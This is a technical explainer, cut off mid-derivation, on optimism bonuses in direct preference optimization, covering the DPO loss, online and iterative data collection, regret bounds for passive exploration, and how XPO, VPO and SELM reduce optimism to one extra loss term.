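# Optimism bonuses in direct preference optimization

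## Background: learning from comparisons, DPO and online data

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a label for the answer that an annotator prefers. An optimism bonus is an extra term in the DPO training loss, meant to make the model try answers whose quality is still uncertain from the existing comparisons, so that later comparisons can resolve the uncertainty. Three groups independently proposed such a term in May 2024: Xie, Foster and colleagues in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (XPO); Cen, Mei and colleagues in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO); and a third group with a method named self-exploring language models (SELM). All three make a small change to a version of DPO that gathers new comparisons during training. Xie and colleagues describe their change as one line of code.

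### From comparisons to rewards

Judging which of two answers is better is often easier than writing a good answer, and this is why developers train on comparisons at all. To learn from them, a method needs some assumption that links the labels to a measure of quality. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden numerical reward r(x, y), and that the chance of an annotator preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

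P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. The model cannot represent circular preferences, where an annotator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

Fitting a reward model means choosing the r that makes the observed labels most probable. This r minimises the sum of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over all pairs, where y_w is the preferred answer in a pair and y_l is the rejected one.

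Comparisons leave one thing undetermined. Add any constant c(x) to the rewards of all answers to a prompt, and no comparison changes:

( r(x, y₁) + c(x) ) − ( r(x, y₂) + c(x) ) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

This is harmless for ordinary DPO, because the constant does not change which policy is best either. But as Cen and colleagues point out, it changes the best policy's score, so it affects a bonus based on that score.

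### From rewards to the DPO loss

In this literature a language model is a policy, written π: a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The probability π(y|x) of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that the model produces one after another. Training starts from a reference policy π_ref, usually a model that has already learned from example answers. The aim is to raise the reward without straying too far from that starting point:

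J(π) = average of r(x, y) over the policy's answers − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over answers that the trained policy gives. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows when the trained policy often gives answers that were rare under the reference. The penalty is included because a learned reward is accurate only on the sort of answers it was fitted to, and because the policy may otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty.

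This objective has an exact solution for any reward function:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

The best policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. It then divides by Z(x), the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all possible answers, so that the probabilities sum to one. The reward matters much more when β is small. One extra unit of reward multiplies an answer's relative probability by about 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1. Xie and colleagues concentrate on small β because only then can the trained model move far enough from its starting point to give really new answers.

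The formula is of little direct use, because nobody can sum over every possible text to find Z(x). Earlier systems therefore fitted a separate reward model and then improved the policy against it by reinforcement learning, a process of repeated sampling and adjustment. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round this. Take logarithms of the solution and rearrange it:

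r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The awkward term β log Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the answer. It is a constant of just the kind that cancels out of every comparison. Substituting this expression into the Bradley-Terry fit therefore removes Z(x) and leaves a loss in terms of the policy alone:

L(π) = −Σ log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ).

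This is the DPO loss. Minimising it fits a reward model and finds that model's best policy in one step. The quantity β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) is the implicit reward. If β is 0.1 and training has made an answer ten times as likely as under the reference, its implicit reward is 0.23. An answer whose probability has not changed has an implicit reward of zero.

Each training step pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The push is stronger the worse the implicit reward ranks the pair, so pairs already ranked correctly by a wide margin have little effect. The loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, so it can fall while the probabilities of both answers fall, provided the rejected one falls faster. Several groups have observed this in practice. Because probabilities sum to one, any probability lost by the answers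 in the data must go to answers outside the data.

### Why a good fit says little about unseen answers

For example, suppose the reference policy gives an acceptable answer to some prompt 99% of the time and a different answer, C, the other 1%. Acceptable answers have a true reward of 1, and C has a true reward of 0. A fitted reward model correctly assigns 1 to the acceptable answers but mistakenly assigns 2 to C. This reward model is right on 99% of answers sampled from the reference policy.

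If we now optimise against the reward model with β = 0.1, the exact solution multiplies the probability of the acceptable answers by e¹⁰ and that of C by e²⁰. After rescaling, C has a probability of about 99.6%. The average true reward drops from 0.99 to less than 0.01, because nearly all the probability is now on the one answer where the reward model was wrong. A heavier penalty would have limited the damage (with β = 1, C ends up at 2.7%), but it would have held back a truly better answer in the same way.

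More careful fitting may not help, since the data may contain nothing about C. Fifty pairs sampled from the reference policy contain a hundred answers, and the probability that none of them is C is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, the reward the model assigns to C depends only on how the network generalises from other answers.

DPO can have this problem even when it fits the comparison data perfectly. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers, of which the reference policy produces only two. In the example, a policy's implicit reward is slightly too low on both of these answers, by the same amount. The errors cancel in the difference, so the policy predicts every comparison between the two answers perfectly. But it gives both of them less probability than the best policy would, and the remainder goes to the third answer,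 about which there are no data. If the implicit reward is 0.1 too low and β is also 0.1, both probabilities shrink by a factor of e, and the third answer gets 63%. Since the reference policy never produces that answer, the KL divergence is infinite and the objective J is minus infinity. Actual language models give almost every text some tiny probability, so in practice the penalty would be very large rather than infinite.

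Song and colleagues also show when such failures can be ruled out. Let ε be the mean squared error of the implicit reward on answers from the reference policy, and let C_glo be the largest ratio π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) that any policy under consideration can reach. The shortfall of the DPO policy is then at most of the order of C_glo · √ε. A small average error therefore guarantees a small shortfall only if the reference policy gives enough probability to every answer the trained policy might produce. The ratio is close to 100 for the answer C above, and it can be many orders of magnitude larger for answers that the reference policy hardly ever gives. Methods that fit a separate, bounded reward model and measure the KL penalty on the policy's own samples need the reference to cover only policies that are near it in KL divergence.

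There is some evidence that the difference also matters in practice. Song and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise text, using DPO with an added KL penalty measured on the model's own unlabelled answers. Compared with plain DPO, this reduced divergence from the reference model from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44% to 50.5%.

### Offline, online and iterative DPO

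The penalty limits how far a policy can drift toward answers that the preference data does not cover. The other remedy is to collect data on such answers, which DPO in its original, offline form does not do. It samples two answers per prompt from the reference policy, has people label them, and trains on the fixed set of pairs. Developers often skip the sampling and reuse a public dataset of answers that other models wrote.

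Online DPO turns this into a loop. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, run it at the level of single training steps:

1. Draw a prompt and sample two answers from the current policy.
2. Ask an annotator, in their case a larger language model, which answer is better.
3. Update the policy with the DPO loss on the new pair, and return to step 1.

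The theoretical papers use a slightly different loop, in which each new pair joins a growing dataset and the policy is the best fit to all the pairs so far. Most experiments use iterative DPO, a coarser variant that samples a large batch from the current policy, labels all of it, retrains, and repeats a few times. Xie and colleagues ran three rounds in 2024, and *TPMM-DPO* (2026) still uses three.

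Iterative recipes differ in their choice of pairs, starting point and reference policy, all of which affect how much the model can learn in a round. The recipe in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) samples eight answers per prompt and pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, whereas Xie and colleagues sample just two. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) begins the loop only after a round of ordinary offline DPO, on the grounds that public preference data are plentiful. Xie and colleagues keep the reference policy fixed. Many others update it as they go, according to *Just Say What You Want* (2024), and *TPMM-DPO* uses a weighted merger of the current and earlier policies. When the reference changes, the penalty in each round measures only the distance from a recent model, so departures from the original model can accumulate.

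The annotator in these experiments is usually another model, because human labels are slow and expensive to collect. Guo and colleagues trained the extra-small version of Google's PaLM 2 on labels from the large version. In *TPMM-DPO*, a reward model with 13 billion parameters scores the answers, and some labels are then flipped at random to imitate noise. Guo and colleagues point out that a reward model fitted to an old, fixed set of pairs may be unreliable on the new answers it has to score. New answers therefore add information only to the extent that the annotator can judge them.

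Even so, human raters preferred the online DPO model's summaries in 64% of cases and the offline model's in 8%, with ties in the rest. The online model was also preferred by 59% to 20% on helpfulness and 60% to 4% on harmlessness. In the summarisation task, the offline model's win rate fell sharply after about 3,500 training steps, while the online model's kept rising. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of online sampling, because the offline model learned from human labels and the online model from labels generated by PaLM 2.

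Collecting data online may correct the error in the invented example above. Once the policy favours C, C appears in the next batch and an annotator can mark it down. This may be slow, because when the policy samples C 99.6% of the time, fewer than one pair in a hundred compares C with a different answer. An answer that the reward model wrongly rates too low is less likely to be corrected, because the policy seldom samples it. Optimism bonuses are meant to address this problem.

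### Regret and sample complexity

Theorists compare such loops by two measures, both based on the objective J. Let J_max be the value of the best policy and π_t the policy in round t. Regret is the total shortfall over T rounds:

Regret(T) = Σ ( J_max − J(π_t) ), summed over t = 1, …, T.

In the invented case, the best policy has a value of about 1.00. The policy that almost always answers C has a value of about −0.45, because it earns almost no true reward and the KL penalty is subtracted from that. Each round spent with that policy adds 1.45 to the regret, so a method that never moves away from it has regret proportional to T. If regret grows only as √T, the average regret per round shrinks as 1/√T, and the policies get better on average.

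Sample complexity is the number of labelled comparisons a method needs to return a policy π within ε of the best, so that J_max − J(π) ≤ ε. When each round uses one comparison, regret of order √T implies a sample complexity of order 1/ε², because the best policy across the rounds is at least as good as the average. Halving ε then takes four times as many comparisons.

Regret adds up how far each policy tried during learning falls short of the best one, while sample complexity is the number of labels needed to find a good policy. Xie and colleagues use sample complexity, and their algorithm returns the best policy from any round, which validation data can identify. Cen and colleagues state their online result as regret. In both cases, the best policy is the one with the highest reward after subtracting the KL penalty, so when β is large, a policy can be nearly optimal and still answer much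 like the reference policy.

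## Whether sampling from the current model is enough

Xie and colleagues call the sampling in online DPO passive exploration because nothing steers the policy toward answers that the data don't cover. If sampling produces unusual answers often enough anyway, an optimism bonus adds a hyperparameter but provides little benefit.

Passive exploration is a narrower term than on-policy sampling. Sampling is on-policy whenever the answers come from the current policy, whatever loss was used to train it. XPO samples one answer of each pair from its current policy, but its exploration isn't passive because its loss includes a bonus that changes which answers the policy gives.

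Two common ways to get more variety without a bonus are raising the temperature and best-of-n selection. Raising the temperature flattens the distribution, so improbable tokens come up more often. Best-of-n selection samples n answers and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. Neither method uses information about what the preference comparisons have left uncertain. A higher temperature makes nonsense more likely along with good untried answers, and best-of-n can only choose among answers the policy has already produced.

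### An example where passive exploration fails

Xie and colleagues prove in Proposition 2.1 that passive exploration can fail badly, using an example with one prompt and two answers. Answer A has a reward of 1 and answer B a reward of ½, so under the Bradley-Terry model A wins 62% of comparisons. The reference policy gives A with probability p = exp(−1/(8β)) and B otherwise. Training chooses between only two policies, the reference policy and the best policy for the KL-penalised objective, so the right solution is available from the start.

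The result holds for any β below log(2)/8, or about 0.087. For any number of rounds T up to ½ · exp(1/(8β)), there is a constant probability that every policy online DPO produces falls short of the best value by at least 1/8. The proof has four steps:

1. Online DPO starts at the reference policy and samples two answers from it. Both are B with probability (1 − p)², which is at least 1 − 2p.
2. A pair that holds B twice carries no information. The two implicit rewards cancel, so the DPO loss on the pair is −log σ(0) = log 2 for every policy. Both candidate policies then minimise the loss equally well, and the proof lets DPO keep the reference policy.
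3. The next round therefore starts from the same place. The chance that all T rounds produce nothing but B is at least (1 − 2p)^T, which is close to 1/e, or 37%, when T = 1/(2p) = ½ · exp(1/(8β)).
4. The reference policy has a value of ½ + p/2. A policy that always answers A earns a reward of 1 and pays a penalty of β · log(1/p) = 1/8, so its value is 7/8. The difference is 3/8 − p/2, which is at least 1/8 as long as p is no more than ½.

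The proof gives a lower bound of 1/e for the probability in step 3. The exact probability is slightly lower (36% for six rounds at β = 0.05), but the conclusion still holds. The choice in step 2 is reasonable, even though DPO could equally have broken the tie in favour of the better policy, because a constant loss has a gradient of zero. A model that starts at the reference policy and follows the gradient would therefore stay there.

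At β = 0.05, the reference policy gives A 8.2% of the time and the bound covers about 6 rounds. At β = 0.02, it gives A 0.19% of the time and the bound covers 259 rounds. At β = 0.01, it gives A once in 268,000 answers and the bound covers about 134,000 rounds.

Six rounds is not a real handicap, because even a method that compared A with B every time would need about 180 labels to tell a 62% win rate from an even one with 95% confidence. With these rewards, the result as stated starts to matter only at a β of about 0.02 or less. However, the 1/8 in the exponent was chosen for convenience and can be larger. If the reference policy gives A with probability exp(−0.35/β), the penalty for always answering A rises to 0.35, and the shortfall is still above 1/8 for small β. The same argument then covers about 550 rounds at β = 0.05 and 20 million at β = 0.02.

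The example uses a different reference policy for each β, so the proposition does not show that lowering β makes a given model explore less well. For a fixed p, the first A arrives after about 1/(2p) pairs on average, whatever β is. The value of β determines how rare an answer can be and still be worth finding. If A's reward exceeds B's by Δ, the best policy gives A more often than B roughly when p exceeds exp(−Δ/β). With Δ = ½, this threshold is 0.7% at β = 0.1, about 1 in 22,000 at β = 0.05, and 2 × 10⁻²² at β = 0.01. When β is small, an answer can therefore be worth finding even if it is too rare to expect by chance. Xie and colleagues give new and correct mathematical proofs as an example.

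Higher temperatures and best-of-n selection help in this example, but the number of rounds needed to see A still grows exponentially in 1/β. At β = 0.02, doubling the temperature takes the square root of the odds of A, which raises its probability from 0.19% to 4.2% and halves the exponent. Sampling eight answers instead of one raises the chance of seeing A to 1.5%, which cuts the number of rounds by a factor of about eight but does not change the exponent.

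The same bound applies to iterative DPO and offline DPO, since only the total number of pairs sampled from the reference policy matters. Xie and colleagues distinguish this failure from the better-known weakness of offline training, which is that its data do not come from the current policy. Here the method samples from the current policy and still fails, because the reference policy covers the good answer so poorly. The problem is easy when measured by coverability, which is at most 2 because a distribution that gives A and B half each assigns every answer at least half the probability that any policy does. XPO's guarantee depends on coverability and has no factor of exp(1/β).

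The example is simpler than a real model, which almost never samples two identical texts. Real pairs therefore nearly always carry some information, and a network may generalise from familiar answers to untried ones. B is best read as standing for all the familiar kinds of answer. Comparing these with each other gives no direct evidence about A, but it may still raise or lower A's probability.

### Why a KL penalty helps plain sampling

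Xie and colleagues remarked in passing that tighter bounds should be possible when β is large. Later work has found such bounds, and some of it needs no bonus at all. The key fact concerns how much an error in the reward estimate costs. If a method fits a reward r̂ and adopts the best policy for it, then

J_max − J(π) ≤ (1/β) · average of ( r̂(x, y) − r(x, y) )²,

where the average is over answers from a policy somewhere between the fitted one and the best one. The cost is quadratic in the error because the best policy under a KL penalty is a smooth function of the rewards. A small error shifts its probabilities slightly, and a slight shift away from a maximum costs very little. Without a penalty, the best policy simply gives the highest-scoring answer, so a small error can switch it to a different answer and cost as much as the error itself.

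Regret grows more slowly when each round's regret is proportional to the squared error rather than the error itself. After t comparisons, the squared error is of order 1/t, which sums to about log T over T rounds. The unsquared error is of order 1/√t, and its sum grows as √T. For 10,000 rounds, log T is about 9 and √T is 100.

In *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) obtained regret of order (1/β) · d · log(N·T), where N is the number of candidate reward functions and d is the eluder dimension, which measures roughly how often a model that fits all the earlier data can still mispredict the reward of a new answer. Their bound has no exponential factor and needs no assumption about the reference policy's coverage. But the algorithm is optimistic, adding an explicit estimate of uncertainty to the reward, and it observes rewards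 directly rather than through comparisons. Logarithmic regret under a KL penalty is therefore not in itself an argument for doing without exploration.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes that argument for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). "Greedy" here means that the method uses its current reward estimate without adjustment, not that it always gives the most probable answer. In each round, the algorithm samples one answer from the current policy and one from the reference policy, obtains a label, refits the reward to all the data, and moves to the best policy for that reward. Although it adds no bonus, its regret grows only logarithmically in T.

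The proof relies on a limit to how far the best policy can be from the reference. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective can change an answer's probability by a factor of at most exp(1/β) in either direction. Every candidate policy can therefore produce every answer that the reference policy can, and the probabilities that any two candidates assign to an answer differ by a factor of at most exp(2/β). The method can therefore learn about every candidate, including the best policy, by sampling only from the current one, because the error on any candidate's answers is at most exp(2/β) times the error on the current policy's answers.

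Wu and colleagues state their Bradley-Terry bound with a factor of exp(1/β), but their proof ends with

Regret(T) ≤ (4/β) · exp(2/β + 1) · d · log(N·T/δ),

where δ is the probability that the bound fails. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) also gives exp(2/β) as the factor for a method without bonuses. Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for preferences that do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, including circular ones, and there the factor in the proof grows as exp(9/β).

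They also ran simulations with six possible answers and five-dimensional features, repeating each run five times. Greedy sampling and optimism had similar regret curves, though greedy sampling did slightly worse as the rounds went on. These runs used β = 1, and further runs of the greedy method alone used β = 1, ½ and ⅓. These values are all far above 0.087, so the simulations don't test the cases in which Xie and colleagues expect sampling to fail.

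### How the two results fit together

The two results are compatible. In the example, regret grows by at least 1/8 per round for up to ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds, so it reaches exp(1/(8β))/16. The greedy bound is far larger. Its leading factor, (4/β) · exp(2/β + 1), is about 80 at β = 1, 5 × 10¹⁰ at β = 0.1, and 5 × 10¹⁹ at β = 0.05. With rewards between 0 and 1, a single round can add at most 2 to the regret, so at β = 0.1 the guarantee doesn't improve on this trivial limit until the number of comparisons reaches tens of billions.

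Wu and colleagues leave open whether greedy sampling needs an exponential factor. The two-answer example partly settles this. Their algorithm also starts at the reference policy and would sample only B for a long time, even though it always draws its second answer from the reference. With only two candidate rewards, the rest of the bound grows polynomially in 1/β over those rounds. Some exponential factor must therefore remain if ties go to the reference policy, although the exponent may be well below 2/β.

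In other papers the exponential is harder to see, because it sits inside a measure of coverage. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, analyse a method that samples first from the reference policy and then from the policy fitted to those first data. To come within ε of the best value, it needs a number of samples of order

max( D²/β², 1/(βε) ) · log N.

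There is no exploration step, and for small ε the number grows as 1/ε rather than 1/ε². The coefficient D² is the largest factor by which the squared error on a single answer can exceed the average squared error on answers from the reference policy. In the two-answer example, the candidate rewards differ only on A, which the reference policy gives with probability p, so D² is 1/p = exp(1/(8β)), and the exponential dependence on 1/β is now contained in D.

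*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) makes the most direct case that ordinary online DPO needs no optimism bonus. It argues that the first batch of comparisons already contains some information about the best policy. Training on that batch moves the sampling policy closer to the best one, so the next batch covers the best policy better, and the gains compound. Offline learning cannot improve its coverage this way, and its error falls only as the square root of the coverage coefficient divided by the number of pairs. The coverage coefficient measures how much more likely an answer is under the best policy than under the sampling policy.

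The condition requires a first batch about as large as the coverage coefficient. In the two-answer example, the coefficient is close to 1/p, or 518 at β = 0.02, while the proposition's lower bound applies to the first 259 pairs. Samples from the current model therefore start to improve later sampling at about the point where the lower bound stops applying. The disagreement is more about whether a first batch of that size is practical than about whether online DPO can learn.

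*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) notes that, with bounded rewards, the coverage coefficient of the best policy is at most exp(1/β). When β is 1, a few samples therefore cover everything the best policy might do. At β = 0.05, the bound is about 5 × 10⁸, so the worst case is severe. For learning from a fixed dataset, the paper also proves nearly matching upper and lower bounds on sample complexity that both contain the coefficient, so no offline method could avoid this dependence in general.

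*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (September 2026) makes the trade-off explicit for both direct rewards and comparisons. When the penalty is strong, the learned policy stays close to the reference policy, whose randomness provides enough exploration. The regret of greedy sampling then grows as a power of log T, with no explicit dependence on the eluder dimension. As the penalty weakens, the policy concentrates on fewer answers and explores less, and adding an exploration method gives a better regret bound.

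Optimistic methods also lose part of their advantage when the penalty is weak. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* studies such a method with K possible answers over T rounds. It finds regret of about (K/β) · log² T when the penalty is strong and √(KT log T) when it is weak, with nearly matching lower bounds. Ignoring logarithms, the change happens where β is about √(K/T), which is about 0.014 for two answers and 10,000 rounds. Below this, the penalty no longer makes learning faster and regret grows as it would without one, though still not exponentially in 1/β.

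### What counts as a small β in practice

Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and β = 0.5 for summarisation in the original DPO experiments, and 0.1 remains a common starting point. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, β = 0.1 is just outside the range of Proposition 2.1 and far too small for the greedy bound to be informative, so neither theorem shows whether sampling from the current model is enough. At β = 0.5, the leading factor in the greedy bound is about 1,200, which is small enough to be meaningful for a dataset of comparisons.

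However, whether β is small depends on the scale of the rewards. DPO has no setting for that scale because it infers the rewards from the labels, and only the ratio of the reward gap to β affects the best policy. For a gap of Δ, the argument behind Proposition 2.1 covers ½ · exp(Δ/(4β)) rounds. At β = 0.1, this is fewer than two rounds when the gap is ½, but about 900 when the gap is 3 (a 95% win rate). With a gap of 3, A has a probability of 1 in 1,800, although fewer than ten direct comparisons would be enough to recognise it as better. So when annotators have clear preferences, 0.1 is already a small β.

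These figures count pairs for a single prompt. Suppose a given kind of answer has a 1 in 1,800 chance of appearing in each draw. A recipe with eight answers per prompt and three rounds draws 24 answers to each prompt, which gives a 1.3% chance of seeing that kind at least once. Across 20,000 prompts, however, the recipe draws 480,000 answers, and about 270 would be of that kind. If the improvement is a general habit, such as checking the arithmetic before answering, a few hundred examples may be enough for the network to learn it and apply it everywhere. If each prompt needs its own unlikely idea, as a hard proof does, examples from other prompts may help little. The case for a bonus is much stronger in the second situation, but the single-prompt theorems cannot distinguish the two.

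Theorists have another reason to care about very small β. Xie and colleagues want guarantees on the reward without the penalty, so they let β shrink as the number of rounds grows. A bound that contains exp(1/β) then becomes useless, because that factor grows too fast as β shrinks. This reason matters less to a developer who wants the penalty for its own sake.

Where passive exploration fails, a bonus does not necessarily fix the problem with few samples. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves a lower bound on how many samples an algorithm must draw from the model, even if it is free to explore. Its hard case again has a reference policy that rarely gives the good answer, with a probability equal to the larger of exp(−1/(2β)) and the inverse of a coverage coefficient. In the two-answer example, both policies fit the data equally well, so an optimism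 bonus that penalizes B even slightly selects the better one. That works because the better policy is already on a list of two. A method that improves a language model by sampling has no such list and still has to come across the rare answer.

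## How optimism becomes one extra term in the DPO loss

XPO, VPO and SELM each add a term to the DPO loss that penalises familiar answers. All three derivations start from optimism, the rule of acting on the most favourable estimate of the rewards that still fits the data. Xie and colleagues give the usual argument for this rule, which is that the policy either earns a high reward or produces new comparisons that show the estimate was wrong.

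### Why confidence intervals are impractical

Optimism is easy to implement when there are only a few options. Suppose a method has tried one answer 100 times, with an average reward of 0.6, and another answer 4 times, with an average of 0.5. If the uncertainty after n trials is 1/√n, adding it to each average gives optimistic estimates of 0.7 and 1.0, so the method tries the second answer next. As it tries the second answer more often, that answer's uncertainty shrinks, and the choice comes to depend on the averages.

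This requires a margin of uncertainty for every answer. Counting trials doesn't work for a language model, which rarely produces the same long text twice. A formula gives the margin for a linear reward model, but Cen, Mei and colleagues consider confidence intervals extremely difficult to construct for arbitrary neural networks, let alone large language models. Training several reward models and measuring their disagreement gives a rough substitute. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), who introduced SELM in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, prefer to avoid the extra work of fitting more than one.

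A more general version of optimism works with whole reward functions instead of margins for individual answers. Let ℓ(r) be the Bradley-Terry loss of a reward function r on all the comparisons so far. The method considers every reward function whose loss is within some tolerance of the lowest, and picks the one with the highest achievable value. This is well defined for any network, but it requires a constrained search over all the reward functions the network can represent. Xie and colleagues note that such problems are usually neither convex nor differentiable, and are intractable in general.

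### Biasing the fit towards high values

The substitute is to replace the constraint with a penalty. Let J(r, π) be the KL-penalised objective when the reward function is r, and let J*(r) be its maximum over all policies. The method then fits the reward by

r̂ = the r that minimises ℓ(r) − α · J*(r).

This is reward-biased likelihood. It gives up some accuracy on the comparisons for a higher value J*, and the optimism weight α determines how much accuracy it gives up for a given increase. With α = 1, a reward function that makes the observed labels 10% less probable still scores better if it raises J* by about 0.11 or more. Cen, Mei and colleagues trace the idea to a 1982 paper by Kumar and Becker on controlling Markov chains, and to more recent work that includes *Maximize to Explore* by Liu and colleagues.

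The biased fit is optimistic in the same sense as the constrained search. Suppose some other reward function r′ fits the data at least as well as r̂, so that ℓ(r′) ≤ ℓ(r̂). Since r̂ minimises ℓ − αJ*,

α · ( J*(r′) − J*(r̂) ) ≤ ℓ(r′) − ℓ(r̂) ≤ 0,

and r′ cannot promise a higher value. The chosen reward function is therefore the most favourable among all those that fit at least as well as it does. Nobody has to compute the size of this set, because the choice of α determines it implicitly.

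In the earlier example with the rare answer C, the correct reward function gives C a 0 and the mistaken one gives it a 2. Both fit equally well as long as no comparison includes C. At β = 0.1, the attainable value is about 0.5 higher under the mistaken function, so the biased fit selects it and the policy starts to produce C. Each comparison of C with an acceptable answer then adds, on average, 0.46 more to the loss of the mistaken function than to the loss of the correct one. With α = 1, about two such comparisons are enough to reverse the choice. The optimism leads to a few bad answers here, but it would have helped the method find C quickly if C had been good.

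### The constant that comparisons leave open

J*(r) looks hard to compute because it contains a maximum over all policies. However, the equation that turns rewards into the DPO loss also gives J*(r). Rearranged, it reads

r(x, y) − β log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = β log Z(x).

The average of the left-hand side over the best policy's answers is exactly J*(r). The right-hand side does not depend on the answer, so the average over answers is trivial:

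J*(r) = β · E[ log Z(x) ],

where E averages over prompts. (The derivation printed by Cen, Mei and colleagues omits this β in its intermediate lines, but the final formula includes it.) The quantity β log Z is a soft maximum of the rewards. It approaches the highest reward of any answer as β goes to zero, and the reference policy's average reward as β becomes large. In the two-answer example at β = 0.05, it is 0.875, the value of a policy that almost always gives A.

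Unlike ordinary DPO, the biased fit has no solution unless a rule fixes the rewards' additive constant. Adding a constant c to every reward leaves ℓ(r) unchanged, but it multiplies Z by exp(c/β) and so raises J*(r) by c. The quantity to minimise falls by αc, so a larger c always lowers it further. Without such a rule, the "optimism" just adds the same large number to every reward.

One possible rule is to require log Z(x) = 0 for every prompt. DPO's implicit reward β log(π/π_ref) already satisfies it, because Z is then the sum of π(y|x) over all answers, which is 1. Under this rule, J*(r) is zero for every reward function, so the bonus is a constant and has no effect on training. Whether optimism bonuses cancel out altogether for this reason is disputed.

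VPO uses a different rule. Choose a calibration policy π_cal, fixed in advance, and require the average reward over its answers to be zero. Averaging the identity above over answers from π_cal instead of π_r makes the reward term vanish and leaves

J*(r) = −β · E_cal[ log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ],

where E_cal averages over prompts and over answers from π_cal. The maximum over policies has disappeared, and so has Z. What remains is an average of log-probabilities that a program can estimate by sampling answers from π_cal.

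The rule does not exclude any policy. For any π, subtracting the π_cal average from the implicit reward gives a reward function that meets the condition and has π as its best policy. VPO can therefore search over policies directly, as DPO does:

π_new = the π that minimises L(π) + αβ · E_cal[ log π(y|x) ],

where L(π) is the DPO loss. The log π_ref part has dropped out because training does not change it. The added term is an ordinary fine-tuning loss with its sign reversed: fine-tuning raises the log-probability of example answers, and the bonus lowers the log-probability of answers from π_cal. The bonus does not name the answers that should gain probability. The probability has to go somewhere, and the comparisons and the network's generalisation decide where.

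### What the calibration policy changes

Centring rewards on π_cal fixes the arbitrary constant, so that J*(r) measures how far the best policy's value exceeds the average reward of π_cal's answers. Changing the calibration policy changes this baseline and can reverse the direction of the optimism.

For example, suppose the reference policy gives A 10% of the time and B 90% of the time, β is 0.1, and no comparison has yet included both answers. All three reward functions in this table then fit the data equally well.

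| Reward of A minus reward of B | Best policy's probability of A | J* if log Z = 0 | J* if π_cal = π_ref | J* if π_cal always gives A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 94% | 0 | 0.226 | −0.224 |
| 0 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.07% | 0 | 0.040 | 0.490 |

The biased fit favors the reward function under which the rare answer A is better when π_cal is the reference policy, and the one under which B is better when π_cal always gives A. The bonus moves the policy away from the answers π_cal tends to produce, so π_cal should represent answers that are already familiar. The last row also shows that, with π_cal = π_ref, making the rare answer even rarer scores slightly higher than leaving the policy unchanged.

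With π_cal = π_ref, the formula for J* is a KL divergence:

J*(r) = β · KL(π_ref ‖ π).

The original objective penalises KL(π ‖ π_ref), and the bonus rewards the reverse divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π). These aims are compatible because the two divergences can differ greatly. Suppose a policy stops giving one answer that the reference policy gives 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves the same way. The penalty KL(π ‖ π_ref) is only 0.01, but KL(π_ref ‖ π) is infinite. The bonus alone therefore has no maximum, and only the DPO loss or a limit on the log-probabilities can stop it from driving the probabilities of familiar answers towards zero.

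### How SELM arrives at the same term

Zhang and colleagues begin with a simpler form of optimism. To the objective for fitting the reward, they add α times the highest reward of any answer. In their example, two reward models assign the same rewards to all the observed answers, but one has a higher maximum reward, at an answer not yet observed. The added term favours that model, and the policy then gives that answer, so an annotator can judge it.

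They then make two changes. They subtract the reward of an answer from the reference policy, so that the bonus measures improvement over the reference, and they include the usual KL penalty. The optimistic part becomes

max over π of: E[ r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y from π and y′ from π_ref.

The subtracted reward does not depend on π, so the maximum is β · E[log Z(x)] minus the average reward of the reference policy. Zhang and colleagues then substitute the implicit reward, for which log Z is zero. This leaves only the subtracted part, −β · E_ref[ log(π/π_ref) ], where the average is over the reference policy's answers. It again equals β · KL(π_ref ‖ π).

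SELM's subtraction therefore serves the same purpose as VPO's calibration with π_cal = π_ref. Adding a constant to all rewards raises both terms of the difference equally, so the constant cancels.

### XPO's route through individual answers

Xie and colleagues reach the term without fixing a constant. They treat text generation as a sequence of decisions, one per token. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and V*(s) is the best KL-penalised value still achievable from state s. At each step, the best policy π* satisfies

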